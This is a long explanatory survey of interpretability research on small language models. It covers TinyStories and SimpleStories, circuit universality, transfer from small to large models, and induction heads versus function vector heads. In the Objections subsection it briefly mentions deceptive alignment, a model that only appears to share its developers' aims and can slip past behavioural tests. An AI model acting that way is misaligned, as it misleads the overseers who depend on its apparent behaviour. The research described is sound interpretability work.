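|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story-trained | 64 | 8 | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 | 4.34 |
| Story-trained | 128 | 8 | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 | 6.87 |
| Story-trained | 256 | 8 | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 | 7.92 |
| Story-trained | 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 6.00 | 5.81 |
| Story-trained | 768 | 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 6.68 | 7.97 |
| Story-trained | 768 | 12 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 7.00 | 8.23 |
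| GPT-2 small | 768 | 12 | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 | – |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 1,280 | 36 | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 | – |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 | 9.31 |

Consistency with the story's opening improves most between widths 64 and 128. Following instructions depends more on depth, and adding a second layer raises the instruction-following score from 5.81 to 7.97. A one-layer model has only one round of attention. Eldan and Li concluded that factual knowledge depends more on width and keeping track of context more on depth. They based this on only nine prompts about facts and six about context, and each model completed each prompt once.

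The model in the last story-trained row has the same width and depth as GPT-2 small but more than twice its consistency score, so the training text must account for most of the difference. However, the test also favours the story models, since it consists entirely of children's stories. GPT-4 graded models trained on text it had partly written, and it gave its own completions the highest marks. Eldan and Li did not compare its grades with those of human readers.

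### Heads and neurons

Eldan and Li also argued that their models are easier to interpret than larger ones. They plotted the attention patterns of a one-layer model with 16 heads on one paragraph, in which Lucy and Tom look for a banana in a park. Several heads each attended a different fixed number of tokens back. Others seemed to follow the content. "The" and "a" attended to "banana" in one head and to "park" in another, while in a third most words attended to the two names. In the banana head, even the "the" in "the park" attended to "banana", though the model correctly predicted "park" next, so that head's pattern alone doesn't explain the prediction.

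To study individual neurons, Eldan and Li ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through the 1M-parameter TinyStories model and listed the tokens that activated each neuron most. They took the first two neurons of the second-to-last layer. Neurons have no natural order, so this is as good as a random choice and guards against picking only clear examples. One responded to pronouns used as the subject of a sentence, and the other to action verbs. The first neuron of another layer responded to adjectives. They chose a fourth neuron because it had the highest activation in the model, and it responded to the first mention of a story's main character. In GPT-2 XL, the first two neurons of one layer had no apparent role.

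Four of the 1M model's 2,048 neurons and two of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 are too few to establish a difference between the models. The test text, 20 children's stories, was also unfair to GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI trained on web pages. A neuron that responds to legal language or computer code would look meaningless on those stories. Eldan and Li did not ablate any head or neuron to see whether the predictions changed as their descriptions implied. They also had no numerical measure of interpretability and no reader who judged the neurons without knowing which model they came from. They called the evidence preliminary and said the section was not the main focus of their paper.

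### Faults in the stories, and a replacement

Finke and colleagues found that 59 percent of the stories in TinyStories contain the words "once upon a time". About one in six contains "a little girl named". They also found duplicates, garbled characters and graphic violence. Duplicates can distort tests as well as training, because a model can score well on a validation story by memorising a copy of it in the training text.

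To check whether their models merely copy training text, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories off after about 40 percent and had the models finish them. The models' endings differed from the originals, and most of the four- and five-token sequences in those endings appeared nowhere in the training text. But Eldan and Li couldn't rule out that the models reuse plots with new details, which is more likely with a dataset this repetitive.

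The repetition is also visible in the weights. Finke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on TinyStories and tabulated how strongly each token raises each possible next token, as one can with attention-only models. The largest of about 10 million entries was for "once" following the start-of-text marker. Stray characters from a text-encoding error accounted for 6 to 10 percent of the most extreme entries, so a researcher reading the weights would spend some effort on that error.

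SimpleStories, a replacement for TinyStories, has about 2 million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o mini. Each prompt specifies a theme, a topic, a style and a narrative feature. It also asks for an opening word of a certain kind that begins with a certain letter, which keeps the stories from starting alike. The most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5 percent of stories. Each story is labeled with its prompt settings, and the code that generated the stories is public.

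The SimpleStories models have 1.25 to 35 million parameters, embeddings included, and each takes at most 12 hours to train on one GPU. With GPT-4o mini as judge, they scored higher than TinyStories-33M, although the older model came close on grammar. Part of the gain came from a new tokenizer that Finke and colleagues built, which has 4,096 tokens in place of GPT-2's 50,257. When they trained the 35M design with GPT-2's tokenizer, its coherence score was 26.7 points lower out of 100. They didn't train a TinyStories model with a tokenizer made for its vocabulary, so the separate effect of the stories remains unknown.

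### Leaving things out of the training text

With a dataset like this, researchers can choose what to leave out of a model's training. Eldan and Li rebuilt TinyStories-Instruct so that no story came with both a summary and a list of required words, then prompted a 33M model trained on it with both. In the example they print, the model used all three words and followed the summary in writing about a bus that envies a shiny new car, but left out the operation that was supposed to make the bus faster. One story is little evidence, but with web text, they could not have been sure that the combination was absent from training.

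The labels in SimpleStories allow larger experiments of this kind. A researcher could train one model on all the stories and another on all except those labeled with betrayal, one of about 60 themes, and then look for what the second model lacks. The labels would not separate the stories perfectly. When Finke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to recover the labels from the finished stories, it identified the topic 49 percent of the time and the theme only 22.5 percent, so a story with another label may still contain a betrayal.

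The stories' narrow content also limits which mechanisms a model trained on them can learn. Such a model could learn the John-and-Mary task, since the stories are full of named characters who give each other things. But comparing years or completing Python docstrings wouldn't help it predict the stories, so researchers can't look in it for GPT-2 small's year-comparison circuit or the four-layer toy model's docstring circuit.

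### Reading an MLP layer from its weights

Small story models are well suited to trying out new kinds of network, because a failed design costs only a day of training. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, used one to attack the problem that stopped the weight-reading method at MLP layers, that no one can divide a neuron's output between its inputs. Pearce and colleagues used bilinear layers, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream *x* and multiplies them:

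neuron output = (*w* · *x*)(*v* · *x*)

Suppose two heads contribute 3 and −2 to both sums. The output is (3 − 2)² = 1, which is the sum of 9 from the first head, 4 from the second and −12 from the two together.

Now choose one output, such as the logit of "swim". The layer's whole effect on it is *x*ᵀ*Qx*, where the table *Q* follows directly from the weights and has an entry for every pair of input directions. Because *Q* can be made symmetric, it splits into eigenvectors *e* with eigenvalues λ:

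*x*ᵀ*Qx* = Σ λ (*e* · *x*)²

Each eigenvector is a pattern in the stream that raises the logit if its eigenvalue λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. The sum exactly equals the layer's original computation.

Pearce and colleagues trained a one-layer model of this kind, with 22 million parameters, on TinyStories. They left out layer normalisation, so the scaling problem of the attention-only models doesn't arise. In one head, 99 of the 100 skip-trigrams with the largest weights for predicting a quotation mark consisted of a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "whisper", followed by a comma or a colon. For "swim", one positive eigenvector responded to water animals as the subject of the sentence, and a negative one responded to rain, puddles and baths. Another positive one responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, apparently because "swim" also begins "swimsuit".

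The skip-trigrams come directly from the weights. The descriptions of the eigenvectors are weaker because they rely on the passages that activate each one most, as Eldan and Li's neuron descriptions did. Pearce and colleagues call the language results preliminary. Their full decomposition also becomes too large to use as networks get deeper. With MLP layers 1,024 wide, decomposing one output produces about a million first-layer eigenvectors in a two-layer network and about 10¹⁸ in a six-layer network.

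A follow-up, *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024), therefore studied a six-layer story model using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features. It used the model's weights to determine how those features interact. In one circuit, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, features for negative words such as "bad" combined with features for negations such as "never" to produce features for "not good" and "not bad".

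### Training for simpler circuits

Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, kept the standard design and changed the training. Their model, based on TinyStories-3M, learns gates that allow only the *k* most relevant neurons and heads to act at each step. The training loss is the sum of the loss with the gates on and the loss with them off. After training they remove the gates, which leaves an ordinary transformer.

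They applied ACDC, the automated circuit search, to the John-and-Mary task. The circuit it found had 30 edges in the best self-ablating model and 79 in the baseline. A sparse autoencoder used 4.01 active features on average to represent that model's activations, compared with 7.22 for the baseline. On another self-ablating model, they had a language model describe each neuron and then predict its activations from the description. The average correlation between predicted and real activations rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

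These gains made the models worse at predicting text. In the 30-edge model, perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) rose 15 percent, from 5.73 to 6.58. The largest increase was 22 percent, slightly more than the 20 percent maximum Ferrao and colleagues report.

The edge counts are also hard to interpret. A model that barely distinguishes the two names would have a small circuit too, because corrupting its edges would hardly change its predictions. Ferrao and colleagues give no task score in their main comparison. The counts don't vary regularly with *k* either. When each layer set its own gates, the circuit had 36 edges at *k* = 8, 30 at 4, 54 at 2 and 36 at 1. Ferrao and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on such simple language probably form simpler circuits than real text would require, so the benefits may not carry over.

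### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, supplied the two things missing from Eldan and Li's argument, a causal test and a measure. They used a pair of models that another researcher had trained on SimpleStories. The two have the same architecture, but training forced about 98 percent of the weights in one of them to zero. For a sample of nonzero weights in the MLP layers, they did the following:

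1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens where the model's predictions change most.
2. Have a language model write short Python functions that try to pick out those places, for example words that follow a verb of speaking.
3. Restore the weight only where a function applies, and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns. Then restore it only where the function doesn't apply.

The score is the smaller of *r* and 1 − *s*, where the first restoration recovers a share *r* of the added loss and the second a share *s*. For example, if *r* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.05, the score is 0.9. A weight counted as explained if its best function scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of all tokens.

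On the text used to write the functions, 21.4 percent of the sparse model's weights passed, compared with 13.2 percent of the ordinary model's. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested the same functions on ten new samples of text and counted only weights that passed reliably, the figures fell to 9.6 and 1.5 percent. Most of the apparent explanations in the ordinary model therefore did not work reliably on new text. Pythia-70M, tested on ordinary text, scored 0.4 percent. The difference between the ordinary story model and Pythia is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that training on simple stories alone makes weights readable. Forcing weights to zero, as in the sparse model, made a much larger difference.

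Single weights may be the wrong unit in an ordinary model. Parameter decomposition instead splits a model's weights into a sum of parts, chosen so that only a few matter on any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, showed on toy models that this can recover mechanisms known in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a complete language model. They added a stricter requirement, that the parts that don't matter on an input can be removed even in the most damaging combination. Many of the parts they found in the attention layers ran across several heads, and they used the decomposition to change by hand how the model predicts emotions. Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters, almost the same size as TinyStories-33M, but they trained it on the Pile, as EleutherAI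 did with Pythia.

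## What researchers expected to transfer, and what counts as the same mechanism

Most people who study toy models and TinyStories models hope to learn something about larger ones. Some wrote down what they expected to carry over before anyone had tested it thoroughly.

### Predictions about larger models

In the paper that introduced induction heads, Elhage and colleagues wrote that both their framework and the concept of induction heads remain "at least partially relevant" for much larger models. This was partly a report of existing results, since they had already seen large models form many induction heads, built in the same basic way as in the two-layer models. They also expected some things to change with size, and speculated that virtual attention heads, which had made little difference in their two-layer model, could matter much more in deeper models, which have far more of them.

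Nanda gave two reasons for studying toy models when he released his own in 2022. The first was that small models contain circuits that recur in larger ones. His main example was induction heads, which he and his colleagues had found in every model they had looked at. Knowing about them had also helped explain the John-and-Mary circuit. The second reason was that toy models teach researchers better methods and intuitions. Work on attention-only models had led him to treat the residual stream as the central object and to separate where a head attends from what it copies. He was less sure that the methods would transfer, because some that worked well on toy models seemed to generalise less well. He guessed that enough carries over to justify a significant amount of work on toy models, provided that researchers carefully test how much does.

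Either reason could hold without the other. Patching works on a large model whether or not it contains any circuit known from a small one. Larger models do have induction heads, but reading tables of words from the weights stops working at the first MLP layer.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025), a position paper, makes the stronger argument that small-model findings reliably generalise. On this view, an intervention that steers a concept in a model with 1 billion parameters should steer the same concept in one with 70 or even 700 billion. The paper bases this on the claims that models of different sizes converge on similar representations and that capabilities grow smoothly with size. Smooth growth is weak support, because scores can improve steadily while the mechanism behind them changes. Growth isn't always smooth either. In EleutherAI's multiplication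 test, the advantage of common numbers over rare ones was far larger in the 2.8B Pythia model than in the 1.0B one.

### The universality argument

Most of these expectations rest on universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Zoom In*, an essay about image-recognition networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still lists it among the field's core hypotheses. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality were true in the strongest sense, researchers could catalogue features once, in something like a periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year.

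To get from a circuit in a small language model to a claim about a large one, the argument needs four premises:

1. Networks contain features and circuits that people can identify and understand.
2. Networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to find the same solutions.
3. Developers train the small and the large model in similar enough ways for this to apply to both.
4. The large model keeps the small model's solution, although it has room for a better one.

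The first evidence for convergence came from image models. Olah and colleagues found curve-detecting neurons in four networks of different design, but called the evidence anecdotal. Neurons in two networks can respond to the same pictures while one detects fur and the other detects dogs' bodies. Olah and colleagues argued that showing two networks share a circuit would require finding matching features in several layers and the same pattern of weights between them. Language-model research had a similar gap. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), researchers often assumed that heads with the same attention pattern in different models were the same kind of head. The paper also analysed the heads' QK and OV circuits, so it could make a claim about circuits.

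The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines strong universality as the same core features and circuits arising in all models trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. It finds evidence only for a weaker form, in which models share common principles but can differ in what they learn. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied this in small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rotations into one. Theory provided a list of features that could solve the task, so the researchers could check which ones each network had learned. According to Rai and colleagues' summary, networks with different random starting weights developed different representations and circuits.

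If the strong form holds, a circuit found in Pythia-160M should also appear in Pythia-12B. If only the weak form holds, the circuit is worth looking for in the larger model, but researchers may find something else.

Universality can also hold at one level but not another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers rarely distinguish between shared features, shared circuits and shared algorithms. Two models may follow the same algorithm using very different circuits, much as two programs can use the same sorting method in different programming languages.

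The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that representations become more alike as models get larger and train on more data. This supports transfer between two large models better than transfer from a small model to a large one, since the small model's representations would have converged less. The similarity may also depend on the layer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models' representations using CKA, a standard similarity score on which 1 means the same geometry. The score was 0.875 before the models settled on an answer and 0.274 afterward. The paper therefore predicts that induction heads and factual recall will transfer between models, and that reasoning circuits in late layers will not. Similar representations don't guarantee similar circuits, so the high score in early layers is only indirect evidence that circuits transfer.

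### Objections

Small models can't do many of the tasks that matter most. By Nanda's figures, a model with 6 billion parameters gets 15 percent of two-digit additions right and one with 20 billion gets 50 percent, so researchers would find little ability to add in a model the size of GPT-2 small. Barez and colleagues cite deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a failure that tests of behaviour can miss. GPT-2 small doesn't show deceptive alignment unless someone trains it to.

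Nanda advised starting with the smallest model that can do a task. This works for grammar and copying, but small models can't do some tasks at all. Defenders of small models can reply that complicated behaviours reuse simple parts, as the John-and-Mary circuit reuses induction heads, but that reply depends on evidence from large models about which parts they reuse.

Attention-only models raise a separate problem because they lack MLP layers, the part of a transformer that is hardest to understand. Elhage and colleagues called this omission "a major weakness" of their work, but argued that ordinary transformers also contain circuits made almost entirely of attention heads. Evidence from GPT-2 small supports this only in part, because the heads in its John-and-Mary circuit also depend on MLP layers. There is also a selection effect, because methods that follow attention heads will mostly find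 circuits made of them.

Studying one narrow task in a real model like GPT-2 small might teach no more than studying a toy model does. Nanda raised this objection himself, describing the John-and-Mary task as cherry-picked and the model as tiny. He answered that the study had uncovered general principles, such as backup heads and the reuse of existing parts, and had produced better tools and a known circuit on which to test other methods. The part about tools has held up, since ACDC's developers scored their algorithm against that circuit. The claim that these principles are general is a prediction about other models, and Nanda noted at the time that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, seemed to do the task through a chain of MLP layers instead.

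Larger models may also have room for several solutions. In earlier research on modular addition (adding and keeping only the remainder, as on a clock face), different training settings led to very different circuits, and one network could contain several of them. The small model's solution could still be one of several in a larger model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) relies on this possibility to predict a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's, with partial success that weakens as the size gap grows. But if several solutions run in parallel, removing the familiar one may hardly change the answer, as happened with the name movers in GPT-2 small. A researcher could then find the expected circuit but misjudge how much the model depends on it.

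Finally, newer models differ from older ones in architecture as well as size. GPT-2 and Pythia give each attention head its own keys and values, while many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share them to save memory. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, intervening on the most influential head flipped 43 to 63 percent of answers in models with the older design and 20 percent in grouped-query models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models and found what looks like the opposite. Circuits were concentrated in one or two heads in grouped-query models and spread out in models with the older design. The two papers don't settle which design has more compact circuits, but both suggest that results from GPT-2 may not apply to grouped-query models, whatever their size.

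### Five senses of "the same circuit"

Testing any of this requires defining what counts as a match. Head numbers can't define a match, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If OpenAI had trained GPT-2 small from another seed, head 9.3, or a head in another layer, might have done what head 9.9 does. Sean Trott, a cognitive scientist, addressed this problem in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025). He borrowed his approach from neuroscience, where researchers compare types of cell across brains by their function, connections, activity over time and gene expression, even though no two brains are identical. He proposed five axes for comparing parts of models and discussed induction heads as an example.

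| Axis | What the two models share | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | a component that does the same job | present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | the point in training at which it forms | similar course through training |
| Positional | its layer, or its relative depth | similar relative depth |
| Relational | its connections to other components | reads from a previous-token head |
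| Configurational | its region of weight space or activation space | untested, as far as Trott knows |

Trott regards only the functional axis as necessary. Two components do the same job if, for example, removing each one changes its model's behaviour in the same way. Agreement on the other axes makes it more plausible that they are the same mechanism, and disagreement is informative if it varies with some other difference between the models, such as their size.

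Relative depth is a better basis than layer number for comparing models of different sizes. The clearest induction heads in GPT-2 small are in layers 5 and 6 of 12, counting from zero, and a two-layer model has no such layers. An induction head of the usual kind must be in a later layer than the previous-token head it reads from, so it cannot be in the first layer of any model.

The relational match is less secure than it appears in the table. Trott treats it as true by definition, because an induction head is half of a two-head circuit. But Elhage and colleagues noted that models that add position embeddings to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, can build induction heads in a second way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy. Pythia models apply position information only to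 the queries and keys, so they can't use this method. An induction head in GPT-2 and one in Pythia could therefore do the same job but depend on different kinds of earlier head.

Comparing raw weights would not work on the configurational axis. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour, so two identical mechanisms can have completely different weights. A fair comparison needs quantities that the rotation does not change, such as the eigenvalues of a head's expanded QK and OV tables. Elhage and colleagues used these eigenvalues to check the induction heads in one two-layer model, and measuring them across many models would be a natural first test.

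Some researchers may not need a theory of this kind if automated methods such as ACDC become good enough to search every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need terms to describe how thousands of discovered circuits resemble each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead proposes an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without working out what that interpretation is, and tries it on toy and pretrained language models.

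### Previous-token heads in 36 small models

Trott tested two of his axes, the developmental and the positional, on 1-back heads, which are simpler than induction heads. A 1-back head attends from each token to the one just before it, like the previous-token head that induction circuits need, and should be useful in almost any language model. He compared models of the same family trained on the same data because he considered this the easiest case, and reasoned that if mechanisms can't be matched there, generalising more widely is hopeless.

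He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M, at 16 checkpoints. That makes 576 saved models, and he ran them all on a 2022 Mac laptop. Twelve of the checkpoints cover training up to step 1,000, and the later ones include steps 50,000, 100,000 and 143,000. Each model read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For a head *h* and a sentence of *n* tokens, the score is

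*R*(*h*) = Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the head's attention weight from token *i* to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always attended only to the previous token would score 1. To follow a model through training, Trott averaged each head's score over the sentences and took the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint.

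In all four sizes, the highest score began to climb at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, though the larger models' scores started to rise earlier, climbed more steeply and reached a higher peak. One curve fitted to all 36 models, with the training step as its only input, explained 95 percent of the variance. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

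The layer positions of these heads were less consistent. In the 14M model, which has six layers, the strongest 1-back heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Positions agreed little across model sizes, apart from some tendency for scores to peak in the middle layers. The results about position, but not those about timing, also changed when Trott measured a head's attention to the previous token relative to its attention to the current one.

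The correlations overstate how similar the trajectories are, because every trajectory starts low and ends high. If one head jumped from zero to its full score at step 512 and another did so at step 1,000, their correlation over these 16 checkpoints would still be 0.87, even though the second took about twice as much training to form. Models of different sizes could therefore differ in timing despite an average correlation of 0.95. Some of the effect of size may also come from taking the highest-scoring head. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so its best head will tend to score higher even if the heads in both models develop alike.

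In Trott's data, the smallest model was the least typical. He measured how far each size's average trajectory lay from those of the other sizes, relative to the spread among its own seeds. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14M model, 3.4 for 70M, 2.4 for 160M and 4.0 for 410M. When he compared models of different sizes, pairs of larger models had more similar trajectories, which fits the idea that models converge as they grow. This also suggests that the models that take the least compute to study are the riskiest to generalise from, though the ratio rises again at 410M.

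All of these measurements describe where heads attend, and Trott calls the assessment "purely behavioral" in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, his blog post about the study. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, it is evidence of association, which can't by itself support a claim about what a component causes. Attention weights can mislead because a head's output also depends on the values it reads. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads sometimes attend to certain tokens as a resting position, where the values are small and the head moves almost no information. Researchers could check for this by scaling each attention weight by the size of the value vector. To find out whether the 1-back heads do the same job in all four model sizes, researchers would have to ablate these heads and see whether, for example, the induction heads in the same model stop finding repeated text.

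## Induction heads and in-context learning, from two layers to seven billion parameters

Researchers have run this kind of ablation on induction heads in models ranging from two layers to 20 billion parameters. The results bear on a well-known claim from small-model research, that induction heads explain in-context learning, which is a language model's ability to use the text in its prompt to make better predictions without any change to its weights.

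In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. These heads would be looser than the ones in two-layer models, which match and copy exact tokens. They would find something similar to the current token earlier in the text and predict something similar to what came next, so they could translate a sentence as well as repeat a name. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

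### Loss at token 500 against token 50

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two senses. In few-shot learning, the prompt contains several worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, and the test is whether the model completes the next one correctly. Olsson and colleagues used a broader sense, that models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens early in it. They measured this as

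loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

averaged over 10,000 texts. Later papers call this the token-loss difference. A value of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since *e* to the power of 0.4 is 1.49.

They preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it can't isolate any particular behaviour, but expected it to correlate on average with performance on few-shot tasks.

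### The evidence at each size

The study covered 34 models. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and six were ordinary transformers with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. Neither happened in the one-layer models. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models that had gone through this phase change were better at predicting the end of "Dursleys" when the name came up again. They were worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

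The coincidence doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues pointed out that a model might be learning at that moment to combine heads in different layers, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for each large model, compared with 200 for each small one, so two changes could fall between the same pair of checkpoints by chance.

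To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that it did the job of the previous-token head. They gave each head a learned number *s* between 0 and 1 and mixed the keys of neighbouring positions:

new key(*j*) = *s* × key(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × key(*j* − 1)

With this change, a single layer can build an induction head. The one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than before. Making induction easier was therefore enough to cause the improvement, though a larger model could also use other mechanisms.

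The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" came from ablation. Setting one head's output to zero while holding all attention patterns at their original values showed that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. The results were harder to interpret in small models with MLP layers, because removing a head also disturbs the neurons that use its output. The paper does not include head ablations for the large models. It estimates that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so the 13-billion-parameter model would need about 10,000 times as much as the 13-million-parameter one.

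"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes three heads selected from its largest model. All three copied repeated random tokens, and so counted as induction heads. One also followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word due next. Another read lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. These examples show that induction heads can do more than copy, but three selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

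The table gives Olsson and colleagues' ratings of the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. A dash means they gave no rating.

| Evidence | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads form as the token-loss difference jumps | medium | medium | medium |
| Changed architecture shifts both together | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablation | strong | medium | – |
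| Examples of abstract matching | – | – | plausibility only |
| Mechanism read from the weights | weak | – | – |
| Similar measurements at all sizes | – | – | analogy only |
| Overall | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

The last argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" was that the curves looked alike from the smallest models to the largest, so a change of mechanism between them should have been visible. The most compelling alternative it gave was that larger models have more heads, so other kinds of cooperating heads might form during the same phase change.

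They found that the token-loss difference settled at about 0.4 in both a two-layer model and the one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their lead within the first ten tokens and improve by about the same amount as small models after that. Few-shot learning improves a great deal with model size, so the token-loss difference is unlikely to track it.

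### Function vector heads

Two research groups later found another mechanism that could explain few-shot learning. When a prompt lists words with their opposites, certain heads, called function vector heads, write a vector representing the task, "give the opposite", at the last position. If a researcher adds this function vector while the model processes a prompt without examples, the model still gives opposites.

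Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models from 70M to 6.9B parameters, all four GPT-2 models and Meta's Llama 2 7B. They used 45 tasks, 26 to find function vector heads and 19 to test the effect of removing heads. Each prompt had ten examples and one question.

To find induction heads, they had each model read 50 random tokens twice. A head's induction score is the share of its attention that goes from each token in the second copy to the token after its twin in the first copy. It takes three steps to compute a head's function vector score for a task:

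1. Average the head's output over many correct prompts for the task.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples in a prompt, so that they no longer show what the task is.
3. Run the shuffled prompt with the head's output replaced by the average, and measure how much the model's score for the right answer rises.

This is activation patching with an average in place of a single cached activation. The second score therefore measures how a head's output affects an answer, while the first describes where the head attends on random text.

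Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function vector score. In seven of the 12 models, the two groups had no head in common, and in the others they shared 5 to 15 percent. But 2 percent is about one head in Pythia-70M and 20 in Pythia-6.9B, so these percentages are based on very few heads. The scores were also correlated. In most models, the top function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. A researcher who removes the best induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function vector heads too.

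### Removing one kind without the other

Yin and Steinhardt first ranked heads by induction score and by function vector score, then mean-ablated the top 1 to 20 percent of each ranking. Ablating function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than ablating induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

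They then repeated the experiment, but kept any induction heads that were also in the top 2 percent for function vectors, and any function vector heads that were also in the top 2 percent for induction. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing the other induction heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing the other function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the damage from removing induction heads in the first experiment had therefore come from heads that scored high on both.

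In Pythia-70M, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects, so a researcher who studied only that model would have missed the difference between them. Its function vector scores were also very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for function vector heads to form.

Yin and Steinhardt used Pythia's checkpoints to follow individual heads through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads began with induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads, then lost them as their function vector scores rose. No head made the reverse change. The researchers conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism that replaces it. They also considered whether these heads might do both jobs, with their induction scores falling only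 because their attention is spread more widely. They found this harder to reconcile with their ablations, in which function vector heads with low induction scores mattered a great deal.

Because the experiment excluded the heads that do both jobs, it can't show whether copying by those heads contributes to few-shot accuracy. The induction score also measures only attention, whereas Olsson and colleagues required an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that attended like induction heads but lowered that logit. If a group contains heads that raise the logit and heads that lower it, their effects could cancel, so removing the whole group could change little even though each head matters.

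Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this kind of cancellation among candidate function vector heads in Pythia-410M, 1B and 1.4B. The models had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled pairs of numbers and label a fifth. On one family of rules in the 410M model, removing the heads that supported the right label lowered its log-probability relative to the wrong label by 0.25. Removing the heads that opposed the right label raised this difference by 0.29, and removing both groups left it almost unchanged. Removing the opposing heads also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

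### How much of the conflict comes from the measure

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why their conclusion differs from the earlier one: the measure of in-context learning, the correlation between the two kinds of heads, and the size of the models. They consider the measure the most important. When they scored the same ablations by token-loss difference, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues' claim therefore partly holds on the measure they used, but the assumption that this measure also tracks few-shot learning does not.

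Even on the original measure, the advantage of induction heads shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither kind of head mattered more than random ones, which is hard to reconcile with Olsson and colleagues' ablations of small models. However, the two studies removed heads differently. Olsson and colleagues zeroed a single head and froze the attention patterns, while the other study replaced the outputs of whole groups of heads and let the rest of the model change in response.

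The earlier study included models of up to 13 billion parameters, although Yin and Steinhardt describe it as a study of attention-only models with one to three layers. It ablated heads only in small models. For large models it offered correlational evidence, without testing whether induction heads caused in-context learning.

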